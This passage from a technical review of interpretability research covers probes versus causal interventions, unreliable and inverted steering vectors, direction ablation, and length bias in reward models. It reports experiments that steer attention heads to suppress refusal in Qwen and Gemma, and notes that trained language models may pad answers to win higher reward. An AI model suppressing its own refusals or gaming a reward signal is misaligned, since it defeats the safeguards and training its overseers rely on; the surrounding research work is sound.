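The birth-year experiment used 8,000 prompts and the 4,096-dimensional activations at layer 8. Emneby and colleagues also used a small transformer trained on sequences from a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random between three unobserved states and emits a symbol at each step. The best way to predict the next symbol is to track the probability of each state given the symbols so far. Researchers can calculate these probabilities, called beliefs, exactly, so they know what the network should output after any change to them. The probes predicted the beliefs from the activations, and the interventions moved the activations by the smallest amount that would change the probe's prediction to a chosen belief.

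| Testbed | Direction | Decoding error | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | Unregularised | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Hidden Markov model | Ridge (λ = 0.1) | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Hidden Markov model | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unregularised | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
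| Llama-2-7B | Ridge (λ = 10,000) | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On the hidden Markov model, the unregularised probe decoded the beliefs about 40 times as accurately as the ridge probe, but its intervention loss was about 110 times as high. The unregularised probe had 91.5% of its squared weight on a single component with a variance of 10⁻¹⁸ (a standard deviation of one billionth), so some of that component's variation may be rounding error.

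On Llama, intervening with the unregularised probe gave a loss of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Ridge and DAS roughly halved that loss. Birth year had a variance of 1 in these data, so the decoding errors mean that the unregularised probe explained 93% of the variance. The DAS direction controlled the output best but explained only 31% of the variance, the least of any direction.

Testing on new examples exposed the problem in only one of the two cases. On Llama, the unregularised probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. This looks like ordinary overfitting. With 4,096 weights and 6,400 training examples, standard least-squares theory predicts an error on new examples 1/(1 − 0.64)² = 7.7 times the training error, and the observed ratio was 7.6. On new sequences from the hidden Markov model,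 however, the unregularised probe decoded about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe, though it still had almost no effect on the output.

A moderate ridge penalty limits the influence of noise in both low-variance and high-variance components, so favouring high-variance directions does not by itself explain ridge's success. The highest-variance component in Llama had a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times the variance along the best ridge direction, which gave that component little weight. The intervention loss also rose again when the penalty was too large. As the penalty λ grows, the weights become nearly proportional to the components' covariances with the target, and in very high-variance components even chance covariances are large. With 8,000 examples, the highest-variance component would typically have a covariance of 1.8 with an unrelated target, more than the related component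 in the table of invented examples.

On the hidden Markov model, the angle between the ridge and DAS directions did not grow, so the loss probably rose for a different reason. Because a larger penalty shrinks the probe's weights, changing the probe's reading by a given amount takes a larger edit, which can push the output too far.

### How far the case for ridge goes

The theory supports only the conclusion that unregularised regression cannot be trusted to find the directions a network uses. Emneby and colleagues say that nothing guarantees ridge regression will find them either. It did so fairly well in experiments on two testbeds, only one of which was a language model. The theory also covers only regression on continuous targets, whereas most probes are logistic classifiers.

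They also chose the ridge penalty from about a dozen candidates by intervention loss, and reported that loss on the same data. The ridge probe's advantage over the unregularised probe is too large for this selection to explain. But they did not report which penalty they would have chosen by ordinary validation on new examples. That validation would have ruled out the unregularised probe on Llama, so the results do not show how much choosing the penalty with interventions helps there.

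A typical swap on Llama also moved the activations about 13 times as far along the ridge direction as along the unregularised one, because activations vary more along the ridge direction. The results therefore show only that the network does not respond to the variation that naturally occurs along the unregularised direction, and it might still respond to a larger change. To check whether inert components might work in combination, the researchers used DAS to search the 100 components with the largest unregularised weights. It found no direction that affected the output, but these components held only 34.8% of the probe's squared weight.

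The DAS swap's control over the model's output was also far from complete. An intervention loss of 6.4 means that after the swap, the model's expected decade still typically missed the source's by about 2.5 decades, compared with 3.7 without it. Some of this error may arise because the model does not know every source person's birth year.

DAS is itself an imperfect reference. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can succeed along a direction the network does not normally use. This can happen when the two prompts differ along one direction that has no effect on the output, and do not differ along a second direction that could affect it. Swapping along either direction alone does not change the output. But if the prompts differ by Δ along the first direction, swapping along the diagonal between the two changes the activation by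 Δ/2 along each, which activates the normally dormant second direction. DAS found such a diagonal in a layer that contributed almost nothing to the task under study.

Emneby and colleagues argue that they limited this risk by copying only values that the source activation really has, but this gives little protection because the swaps in the illusion also copy real values. Their choice to intervene on the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, helps more, because Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely there. The 26-degree angle between the ridge probe and the DAS direction is also reassuring. A ridge probe should give little weight to a dormant direction, because that direction doesn't vary with the target. If half of the DAS direction's squared length were dormant, the angle would therefore be at least about 45 degrees.

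Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a related problem in a classifier. They applied TTPD, a truth probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements, to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model followed instructions to answer falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights. Removing the 16 best-aligned features changed the model's true-or-false answer for only 6.1% of statements. Removing 16 features chosen by both alignment and activity changed it for 17.6%. A rarely active feature contributes little however well it aligns with the probe, just as a large weight on a component with little activity contributes little to a prediction.

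### Readable before causal

Studies of models during training suggest that information can become readable long before a network uses it. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters at eight points in training. Logistic probes predicted the target variable with an AUROC of at least 0.990 by step 1,000 of 143,000. Yet the effect of adding the probe's direction to the activations differed significantly from that of adding random directions in only five of the 48 combinations of model and training step, and about two would do so by chance. Four of the five were negative and occurred within the first 2,000 steps.

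The models learned to express the information in their answers. In the largest one, the AUROC of its own answer scores rose from 0.524 at step 1,000 to 0.909 at the end of training. By then the network must have been using the information in some form, so steering probably had no effect because the network did not use the probe's direction.

The fixed edit size makes it harder to compare effects across training. Xun always added a vector of length 1 in the main test, but the typical size of the largest model's activations along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16. The edit was therefore about 26 times the typical size early in training and less than half of it at the end. Where the standard edit had no effect, larger edits had none either. However, the replication in another model family, OLMo-2, was weak by the study's own criteria.

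Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, compared probe accuracy with model behaviour during training. In Pythia-410M, a probe's ability to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural improved fastest around step 300, while the model's accuracy on a test of subject–verb agreement improved fastest around step 1,400. Part of this gap may come from simple word cues. A classifier given only the last word before the verb was 84.7% accurate, and the probe overtook it only after about 1,000 steps. Information beyond the last word may therefore have become readable only shortly before the model's behaviour improved.

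When intervening on a direction does not have the expected effect, the network may still use the information in a form that no single direction captures. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found informative probes in two models that process both text and images. Intervening on a single direction had the expected effect in Chameleon-7B but not in BAGEL. Removing a 16-dimensional subspace from BAGEL also had no selective effect, which the study attributes to the information being entangled with the model's general abilities.

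## Steering vectors that push behaviour the wrong way

Many of the interventions described so far failed because they had little effect. A steering vector can also fail by having a clear effect in the wrong direction. Some vectors promote the intended behaviour on most inputs but suppress it on the rest. Others suppress it on average, even though they separate examples of the behaviour from counterexamples almost perfectly.

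### How researchers compute and score a steering vector

The usual recipe starts from questions with two answers, one of which matches the behaviour of interest. In a dataset on short-sightedness, for example, a question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and taking the 10 dollars is the matching answer. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, ran each question x through a model twice, once followed by the letter of the matching answer, y₊, and once by the letter of the other answer, y₋. They recorded the activation a at that letter in one layer and averaged the differences over n questions:

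v = (1/n) Σ [a(xᵢ, y₊) − a(xᵢ, y₋)].

To steer the model on a new question, they added λv to the activation at the last token, where the multiplier λ sets the strength. They scored the result by the logit difference

m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋),

where a logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts scores to probabilities. They repeated this for seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the values of m. The slope of that line is the *steerability*. If m rises from −2 to +2 as λ goes from −1 to 1, for instance, the steerability is 2. A model's fixed preference for the letter A shifts m equally at every λ, so it does not affect the slope.

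### Inputs that move the other way

Earlier work had mostly reported average effects. Tan and colleagues calculated the slope separately for each question in 40 datasets, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They call a question *anti-steerable* if its slope is negative, meaning that adding the vector makes the matching answer less likely. In several datasets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable.

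A vector unrelated to the behaviour would also lower m on about half of the inputs, so a share near half is not by itself evidence of a systematic reversal. The distribution of the slopes is more informative. In some datasets, including the one on short-sightedness, the slopes formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero, which suggests that some property of the questions divides them into groups.

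One such property is the letter of the answer that matches the behaviour, which also determines its position because option A always comes first. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data so that "A" and "B" each matched the behaviour in half of the questions. The vector for willingness to accept a neutral new goal still worked better when the matching answer was "B", while one for self-awareness worked better when it was "A".

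Balancing the answer letters removes the letter contrast from the steering vector, but the vector's effect can still depend on which letter matches the behaviour. When "B" is the matching answer, each difference of activations contains the behaviour plus the contrast between B and A. When "A" is the matching answer, it contains the behaviour minus that contrast, so the contrast cancels in the average if it is equally large in both cases. But to promote the behaviour on every question, the same vector has to raise logit(B) − logit(A) when "B" matches and lower it when "A" matches. If the network were linear after the steered layer, adding the vector would change this difference by the same amount on every question, so steering would promote the behaviour for one letter and suppress it for the other. Steering can work for both letters only if later layers combine the behaviour with the options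 in the question.

Suppose a steering vector promotes the target behaviour to some extent, which adds h to the slope whichever answer letter matches the behaviour. If the vector also promotes the letter "B", with strength g, the slope is h + g when "B" matches and h − g when "A" matches. If g is greater than h and each letter matches equally often, half of the inputs are anti-steerable even though the average slope, h, is positive. The letter is an effect modifier, whereas balancing the training data is a remedy for confounding.

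Because the experimenters assigned the letters at random, the difference in steerability between "A" and "B" questions is good evidence that letter or position changes the effect of steering. Their similar finding for "Yes" and "No" is harder to interpret because the statement in the question determines which word matches the behaviour, so the two groups of questions also contain different statements. In many datasets, neither factor explained most of the variation.

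The average effect of such a vector depends on the test set. Suppose that 60% of inputs have a slope of +2 and 40% have a slope of −1. The average is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, so the vector appears to work. If p is the share of inputs in the first group, the average is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1,

which is negative when p is below one third. With 30% of inputs in the first group the average is −0.1, and with 20% it is −0.4. Neither the vector nor any input's response to it has changed. This is not a strict Simpson's reversal, because the experimenter adds the same vector to every input and each average is correct for its own mix. Reporting the full distribution of slopes would reveal both groups.

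Datasets with higher steerability in one model also tended to have higher steerability in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues repeated their search for the best layer on the datasets with the lowest steerability, and the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them, so steering at the wrong layer does not explain the poor results.

### Geometric predictors of unreliable steering

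*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) looked for properties of the training activations that predict which behaviours steer badly. The study used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 of these datasets, with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions per dataset. An input counted as anti-steerable if adding the vector once (λ = 1) lowered its logit difference.

One predictor was directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between v and the individual differences that v averages. The other was separability along v. Braun measured it by projecting the activations onto the line through the two class means, then dividing the distance between the means by the typical standard deviation within a class. Datasets with higher values on either measure had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

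The individual differences point in quite varied directions, even in the datasets where steering worked best. In those datasets they were on average about twice as long as v, and in the datasets where steering worked worst they were more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset have the same length, their average cosine with v is the length of v divided by that length, so these ratios correspond to average cosines of about 0.5 and less than 0.25.

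Braun also tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. For a given dataset, they produced vectors pointing in different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, but no prompt was clearly best. Depending on the prompt, steering moved between 29% and 43% of all inputs the wrong way. The share was 9.5% to 22.5% in the six datasets that steered best and around half in the six worst, where the average effect was negative for some prompts.

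Braun concludes that steering is unreliable mainly because of how a model represents the behaviour, which a single direction may approximate badly. The prompt experiment is weaker support for this than it appears, because it used the same multiple-choice test for all seven vectors. If the answer letters change the effect of steering, they could limit all seven vectors equally.

Another check, of whether the classes in the worst datasets are separable along directions other than v, is uninformative. Braun trained linear classifiers on 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions each and found that they fully separated those same activations. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can usually do this for any labelling.

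The thesis describes its findings as correlational. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that separability also correlates with steerability in several model families, even after controlling for major confounders. This makes separability more useful for predicting which vectors will work, but does not show that improving it would make steering more reliable.

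### Vectors that suppress the concept they detect

*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) found mean-difference vectors in the outputs of individual attention heads that point towards examples of a concept but steer the model away from it. Adding these vectors makes the model express the concept less, and subtracting them makes it express the concept more. Poor separation cannot explain this reversal, because the vectors distinguish examples of the concept well from counterexamples.

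An *inverted-steering vector* has to meet three thresholds, which the researcher chooses:

- Separation is the AUROC of the projection onto the vector, with examples of the concept as positives.
- Effect size is the highest average concept score reached by subtracting the vector minus the lowest reached by adding it.
- Monotonicity is the rank correlation between the steering strength and the average concept score, which must be strongly negative.

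The last two use only strengths that do not degrade the model's output. A *regular-steering vector* meets the same separation threshold but has a positive correlation and an effect in the expected direction. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one inverted vector for wealth-seeking had an AUROC of 0.97 and a monotonicity of −1, so the average score fell at every increase in strength. The definition uses averages over questions, so scores on individual questions may still move in the intended direction.

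Torop and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B on five concepts: corrigibility (willingness to accept changes to one's goals), wealth-seeking, short-sightedness, refusal and truthfulness. For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, they used validation questions to pick the three strongest inverted vectors and the three strongest regular ones, then measured them again on test questions. This shows that inverted vectors exist in all 15 combinations, but the resulting total of 45 inverted vectors doesn't measure how common they are.

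The complete count for Gemma, across all five concepts, includes 529 head vectors and 91 whole-layer vectors that separated the concept well enough to be candidates, usually with an AUROC of at least 0.85. The table shows how many of these had a monotonicity of at least 0.8 in absolute value.

| Minimum effect size | Heads: regular | Heads: inverted | Layers: regular | Layers: inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
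| 0.1 | 95 | 85 | 13 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 52 | 42 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 21 | 8 | 0 |

At the lowest threshold, inverted vectors made up 16% of all candidate heads and 47% of the heads with a steady effect of either sign. So in Gemma's heads, good separation barely helps predict the sign of the effect. Steering a whole layer is much safer, since none of the inverted layer vectors had an effect of 0.3 or more. These counts come from multiple-choice questions, where answer letters could contribute, but inverted vectors also appeared with free-text answers.

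Confounding could produce such a vector. Suppose that u is the strength of a concept in the prompt, that a head's output h is u plus a little noise, and that the model's final score for the concept is

y = 3u − h.

The head detects the concept and partly counteracts what other components do with it. Across prompts, h and y rise together because u raises both. The slope is about 2, from the omitted-variable formula b + ad with b = −1, a = 3 and d close to 1. But if a researcher adds 1 to h while the prompt stays the same, y falls by 1, so the causal effect is negative. Across a whole layer, the components that promote the concept would usually outweigh the ones that counteract it, which fits the rarity of inverted vectors there.

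### Predicting the sign from later heads

Measuring the effect of every head on generated text is expensive, so Torop and colleagues developed a cheaper test. They steer one head and record how the outputs of later heads move along those heads' own concept vectors, at the last token of the question, before the model writes anything. For a steering strength α, the response of one later head is

κ(α) = (average change in its projection) / (standard deviation of its projection without steering).

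The slope of κ against α is the *representation response*. Suppose a later head's projection normally has a standard deviation of 2, and steering at α = 5 lowers it by 1 on average. Then κ is −0.5, and if κ is proportional to α, the slope is −0.1. The test averages this slope over all later heads that separate the concept well. A negative average predicts an inverted vector, because the later heads respond as if the concept were less present.

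This average distinguished the 45 inverted vectors from the 45 regular ones with an AUROC of 0.91. Its sign alone gave 82% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. For the 36 vectors with the strongest and steadiest effects, the AUROC was 0.99. But all 90 vectors were extreme cases, so the accuracy for ordinary heads is probably lower.

The researchers then used the prediction to improve *inference-time intervention*, a method that steers the heads with the best separation, all with the same sign. Their version reverses the sign for heads with a negative average response. They tested both methods on promoting and suppressing each concept in each model, and the new version did better in 27 of 30 experiments, with gains of 0.9% to 138%. With test sets of 152 to 641 questions, the smallest gains are within the range of noise. The researchers had tuned the number of heads separately for each method,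 so they also compared the two methods on the validation questions using equal numbers of heads. The new version did better in 147 of those 180 comparisons.

All three exceptions were in Qwen. When the goal was to suppress refusal, the original method lowered the average refusal score from 2.66 to 2.21 on a scale from 1 to 4, but the version with reversed signs raised it slightly, to 2.72. The predicted signs were evidently wrong for some important heads.

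An experiment on refusal in Gemma shows what the inverted heads contribute:

| Method | Score when promoting refusal | Score when suppressing refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Same sign for all heads | 2.48 | 2.46 |
| Predicted inverted heads left out | 2.73 | 2.26 |
| Predicted inverted heads reversed | 3.18 | 2.15 |

Steering all heads with the same sign had almost no effect in either direction because the heads' effects cancelled out. A researcher could have wrongly concluded that these heads do not control refusal.

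### Which explanations the evidence supports

The answer letter is the best-supported cause of anti-steerable inputs because the experimenters randomised it. It explains much of the variation in some datasets and little in others. It is a *spurious correlate*, a feature other than the behaviour that influences the result, and there may be others that nobody has yet varied.

Weak separation predicts anti-steerable inputs but may not cause them. If different questions express a behaviour in different ways, that could both weaken the separation and make steering inconsistent. Weak separation also cannot explain inverted vectors, which by definition separate their concepts well.

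In a linear network, adding the same vector would always have the same effect on a given pair of letters, so nonlinearity must play some part. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) attributes the most damaging directions to the network's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which its outputs respond to small changes in an activation. Along those directions, the Jacobian varies erratically from input to input. This could explain why the same vector helps on one question and harms on another. It explains inverted vectors less well, because their average effect changes steadily in one direction as the strength increases.

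*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted failed prompts into types and linked high sensitivity to perturbations with near-zero steering effects. The most common type, "wrong direction", accounted for 30% to 90% of failures. In these prompts, the activation started on the negative side of the steering vector and the model's top prediction was not the target. The label does not mean that steering reversed the behaviour, and some of these prompts may have moved in the right direction but not far enough.

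Later components might also compensate for the change in a steered head. The negative responses of later heads are consistent with this, but Torop and colleagues call the response a "diagnostic correlate" of the inversion, not its explanation. A steered head that directly suppresses the concept could produce the same pattern. Ordinary compensation would only shrink the effect towards zero, so later components would have to overcorrect to reverse it. Researchers could test this by holding the later heads at their unsteered values. If the inversion disappeared, those heads would mediate it.

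### A direction that controls the output language

Some directions can be used both to detect a property and to control it. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) studied which language a model writes in, using seven models of about 1 to 27 billion parameters from four families. For each layer, Srivastav calculated the principal components of activations from translated sentence pairs and kept the component that best separated the two languages.

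At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, adding this direction to switch the model from English to Chinese produced text with 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of equal length. Steering from Chinese to English reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while the random vector reduced it only to 86.6%. In four larger models, at least one combination of layer and strength gave complete control each way.

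Switching the language sometimes disrupted other behaviour. On 200 science questions, moderate steering made Qwen 3.5-2B reason in Chinese 98% of the time but reduced its accuracy from 92.0% to 80.5%, mainly because more answers had an invalid format. Strong steering would look better if judged by language alone, because it produced Chinese every time, but none of the answers were valid.

Language may be easy to control because it directly determines which tokens the model writes. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a similar contrast when it measured the angle between the direction that best detects a behaviour and the one that best controls it. The angle was near 0° for output format but about 83° for whether a model invents facts about things that do not exist. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a direction in a Gemma model that accurately detected whether earlier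 gains or losses had been realised, but steering along it did not reliably change the model's risky choices.

### Sufficient and necessary directions

Steering experiments test whether a direction is *sufficient*, meaning that adding it produces the behaviour under the tested conditions. They do not show that the direction is *necessary*, meaning that the behaviour cannot occur without it, because a model may have several ways to produce the same behaviour. They also do not show that the model normally uses the direction, since a large enough push can activate a mechanism that is usually inactive.

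Researchers usually test necessity by ablating the direction. With v scaled to length 1, they replace each activation a with

a − (v · a)v,

which removes the component along v and leaves everything else unchanged. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this in an 80-layer model with a direction that makes its answers derail. The study removed the direction at every layer, because later layers could otherwise restore it. In two runs of 50 answers each, the number that derailed fell from 21 to 9 and from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most answers but not the behaviour. The direction therefore carries much of the behaviour, but the answers that still derailed show that it is not strictly necessary.

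Srivastav also ran an ablation on Qwen 3.5-2B, which had little effect in the early and middle layers but reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 17.6% at the last layer. Srivastav interprets the drop as a fallback to English and does not claim that the direction is strictly necessary. The ablation set the language coordinate to its average over the sentence pairs, which lies halfway between Chinese and English. For a model writing Chinese, this amounts to steering halfway towards English, so the result does not isolate the effect of removing language information.

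*Refit the Probe* (2026) objects more generally that ablating a single probe direction often leaves the property readable elsewhere in the same layer. Suppose two coordinates each hold a copy of the answer to a task, and the probe reads only the first. Clearing that coordinate leaves the second copy intact. If the model still solves the task, it may be using the second copy, so the answer could still be necessary. If the model fails, it depended on the first coordinate, but the answer was still present in the layer. Neither result tests whether the model can manage without the information. The paper proposes training a new probe after the ablation to see whether it can still recover the property.

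The objection applies less to mean-difference vectors than to the weights of trained probes. Removing the component along v = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means, makes the two means equal. By the concept-erasure theorem discussed earlier, no linear classifier can then do better than a constant prediction on the data used to compute v. The concept may still be encoded non-linearly, or at other layers or token positions, so a new probe is still worth training on fresh examples.

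## What reward models reward once other attributes are held fixed

Steering and ablation change a network's activations. With a reward model, researchers can also change the text it scores and measure how the score changes. They have studied length most, because a language model trained to earn high scores may learn to pad its answers if the reward model gives longer ones higher scores.

### The correlation between reward and length

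Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three sets of preference data. The scores correlated with response length at 0.72 for answers to general questions (WebGPT), 0.55 for answers to technical questions (Stack) and 0.67 for conversations (RLCD). Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, also found that longer responses tended to score higher, in a sample of 4,000 scored by a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness.

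When Singhal and colleagues used their reward models to train language models, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. They sorted responses into 20-token length bands and, within each band, compared the reward before and after training. Gains within bands made up 2% of the total increase in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

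These results could come from a reward model that favours length or from one that favours information, since saying more usually takes more words. Comparing answers within length bands does not distinguish the two, because length is a mediator between training and reward. If training made answers more informative and therefore longer, the comparison would attribute the reward for the extra information to length.

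Singhal and colleagues also balanced the preference data so that longer responses no longer won more often than shorter ones. The correlation between length and reward fell to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack, but only to 0.62 on RLCD. The imbalance in the training data therefore seems to explain most of the correlation on WebGPT and Stack. However, the balanced WebGPT model predicted human preferences with only 52.6% accuracy, down from 61.5%, so it had also lost most of its ability to recognise better answers.

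In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the untrained model's 56% of the time, almost as often as with the learned reward model (58%). But when the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the untrained model, it won only 48% of comparisons, despite being longer on average (141 tokens against 118). Training for length alone had evidently changed something else about the answers.

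### Rewriting a response twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, treat the question as one about causal effects. The naive method subtracts the average reward of responses without an attribute from the average reward of responses with it. The quantity they want is the average treatment effect,

E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))],

where R is the reward, x is the prompt, and y(1) and y(0) are versions of the same response that differ only in the attribute. A data set contains only one of the two versions, so they ask GPT-4o to write the other and to change nothing else.

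The rewriter does change other things, such as typos and formatting. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) deals with this by asking for a second rewrite that restores the original attribute, then comparing the two rewrites with each other. Let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y that sets the attribute to w. For a response that has the attribute, the single-rewrite estimate is

R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)),

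and the double-rewrite estimate is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

For a response without the attribute, RATE swaps 0 and 1 and reverses the order of the subtraction. It then averages the double-rewrite estimates over all responses.

To test the method, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that start with one. The table shows the rewards for two of these reviews.

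| Original review | Reward | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

On these two reviews, the naive difference is −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4. Rewriting the first review once removes both its initial vowel and its typos, so the reward for correct spelling looks like a penalty of 2.0 for starting with a vowel. The second rewrite is also free of typos, and comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 0. In the second review, the first rewrite accidentally adds "ex-" when it changes "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend". The second rewrite begins "My ex-girlfriend", so "ex-" appears on both sides of the comparison.

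### When the errors do not cancel

Double rewriting gives the right answer on average if two assumptions hold. First, the accidental features of a rewrite follow the same distribution whichever way the rewriter changes the attribute. Second, the reward is the sum of a part that depends on the attribute and on features the rewriter never changes, and a part that depends on the other features it may change. Reber and colleagues prove that these assumptions are sufficient but do not claim that they always hold.

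RATE can get the sign of an effect wrong when the first assumption fails. Suppose a reward model subtracts 0.2 points for extra length and adds 0.5 for a worked example, and the rewriter always includes an example when lengthening an answer and omits it when shortening one. Every pair of rewrites then differs in both respects, so RATE estimates the effect of length as −0.2 + 0.5 = +0.3 instead of −0.2, and further rewriting would not correct the error.

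Errors that build up with each rewrite also violate this assumption. If each rewrite adds polish worth 0.3 points, the second rewrite scores 0.3 points higher than the first from the added polish. The estimate is then 0.3 points too high for responses that originally had the attribute and 0.3 points too low for the others, and these errors cancel only if the two groups are the same size.

For an example that breaks the second assumption, suppose a reward model adds 1 point for a joke in a casual answer and subtracts 1 for a joke in a formal answer. The original answers are casual, but the rewriter makes everything formal. A joke raises the reward of the original answers by 1, but RATE estimates an effect of −1. Formality is an effect modifier here, so the estimate is correct for formal text but not for the casual text the researcher asked about.

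### RATE on test cases and on real reward models

As Reber and colleagues added more typos to the reviews starting with a vowel, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate (RATE) stayed close to it. In a second test, they estimated the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should be about zero, and made length and positive sentiment increasingly correlated in the data. The naive estimate changed greatly as the correlation increased, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and RATE stayed near zero.

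In the most extreme version of this data set, every positive review was long and every negative one was short. No regression could separate length from sentiment in that version, just as none could separate types of reasoning from the benchmarks they came from. Rewriting the reviews makes it possible to separate length from sentiment, because it creates the missing short positive and long negative reviews.

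A third test measured the effect of helpfulness on the scores of the reward model ArmoRM. RATE's estimate hardly changed as helpfulness became more correlated with complexity. This is weaker evidence, because the true effect is unknown and an estimate can be steady but wrong. In the example about worked examples, RATE would report the same wrong value, +0.3, whatever the mix of original answers. Exposing that kind of error requires tests where the true effect is known.

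For three widely used reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. They also examined an NCSOFT reward model designed to remove length bias and other biases of an earlier model. By RATE's estimate, the improvement was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues report that the two methods disagree about the size of effects, but do not claim that any effect changed sign.

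The paper also prints ArmoRM's scores for small random samples. One contains eight answers from ELI5, a collection of questions answered in simple terms, of which four are long and four short. The effects of length in this sample work out as follows:

| Method | Estimated effect of length |
|---|---|
| Naive difference | +0.0141 |
| One rewrite | +0.0188 |
| Two rewrites | +0.0020 |

The effect shrinks but does not reverse. For eight film reviews rewritten for sentiment, the naive difference is −0.003 and the double-rewrite estimate is +0.007. The standard error of the naive difference is about 0.012, so the opposite signs are not evidence of a reversal.

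The ELI5 sample also suggests caution about the conclusion on length. Lengthening the four short answers raised their scores by 0.029 on average, while shortening them again lowered the scores by only 0.004. The rewriter's general improvements could explain this, but some added content also remained after the shortening. In one answer, the rewriter added explanations to a bare list of the advantages of solid-state drives, then kept some of them when it shortened the answer. If the two rewrites differ less in length and content than long and short answers normally do, RATE will give a smaller estimate of the effect even when the reward model's response to each extra word is the same.

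### Padding an answer and adding to it

"Does the reward model favour length?" can mean two things. One is whether the score rises when an answer gets longer without saying anything more. The other is whether it rises when an answer gets longer because it says more. Suppose the reward is

2 × information − 0.5 × length,

and each unit of information takes one unit of length to express. Padding an answer by one unit lowers the score by 0.5, while adding a unit of information raises it by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If length always tracks information in the data, the slope of reward on length is also +1.5, so the correlation is positive even though padding lowers the score.

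An estimate of the effect of padding has to hold the amount of information fixed, because information is a confounder. Length is a mediator of the total effect of adding information, so it should be left free to change when estimating that effect. Length can also be a confounder when the question is about a third attribute, such as bullet points, which writers use more in long answers. Shen and colleagues' causal diagram shows length as a confounder, which suits their aim of getting a reward model to learn what people actually want, but it would be the wrong diagram for estimating the effect of length.

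The instruction to make an answer longer and "change nothing else" does not clearly isolate either effect. Mathematics problems allow a cleaner comparison, because a short solution can already be complete. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses three solutions to each school mathematics problem: a concise correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a verbose version of the correct one (477 words). If padding does not affect a reward model's scores, the model should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is concise or verbose.

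All five reward models tested failed this standard, but in different directions. The oldest, based on the language model DeBERTa, performed at chance when the correct solution was concise but usually preferred the correct solution when it was verbose. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to prevent length bias, often ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

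One of these newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still had a correlation of 0.267 between reward and length on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models. This resembles the formula above, where longer answers score higher overall but padding lowers the score. It is not a strict Simpson's reversal, because the two results come from different data. The mathematics comparison relies on a single rewrite. The same language model wrote the original solutions and the verbose versions, which limits differences in style, but any mistakes it introduced while lengthening them would also lower their scores.

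### Corrections that leave a bias or create the opposite one

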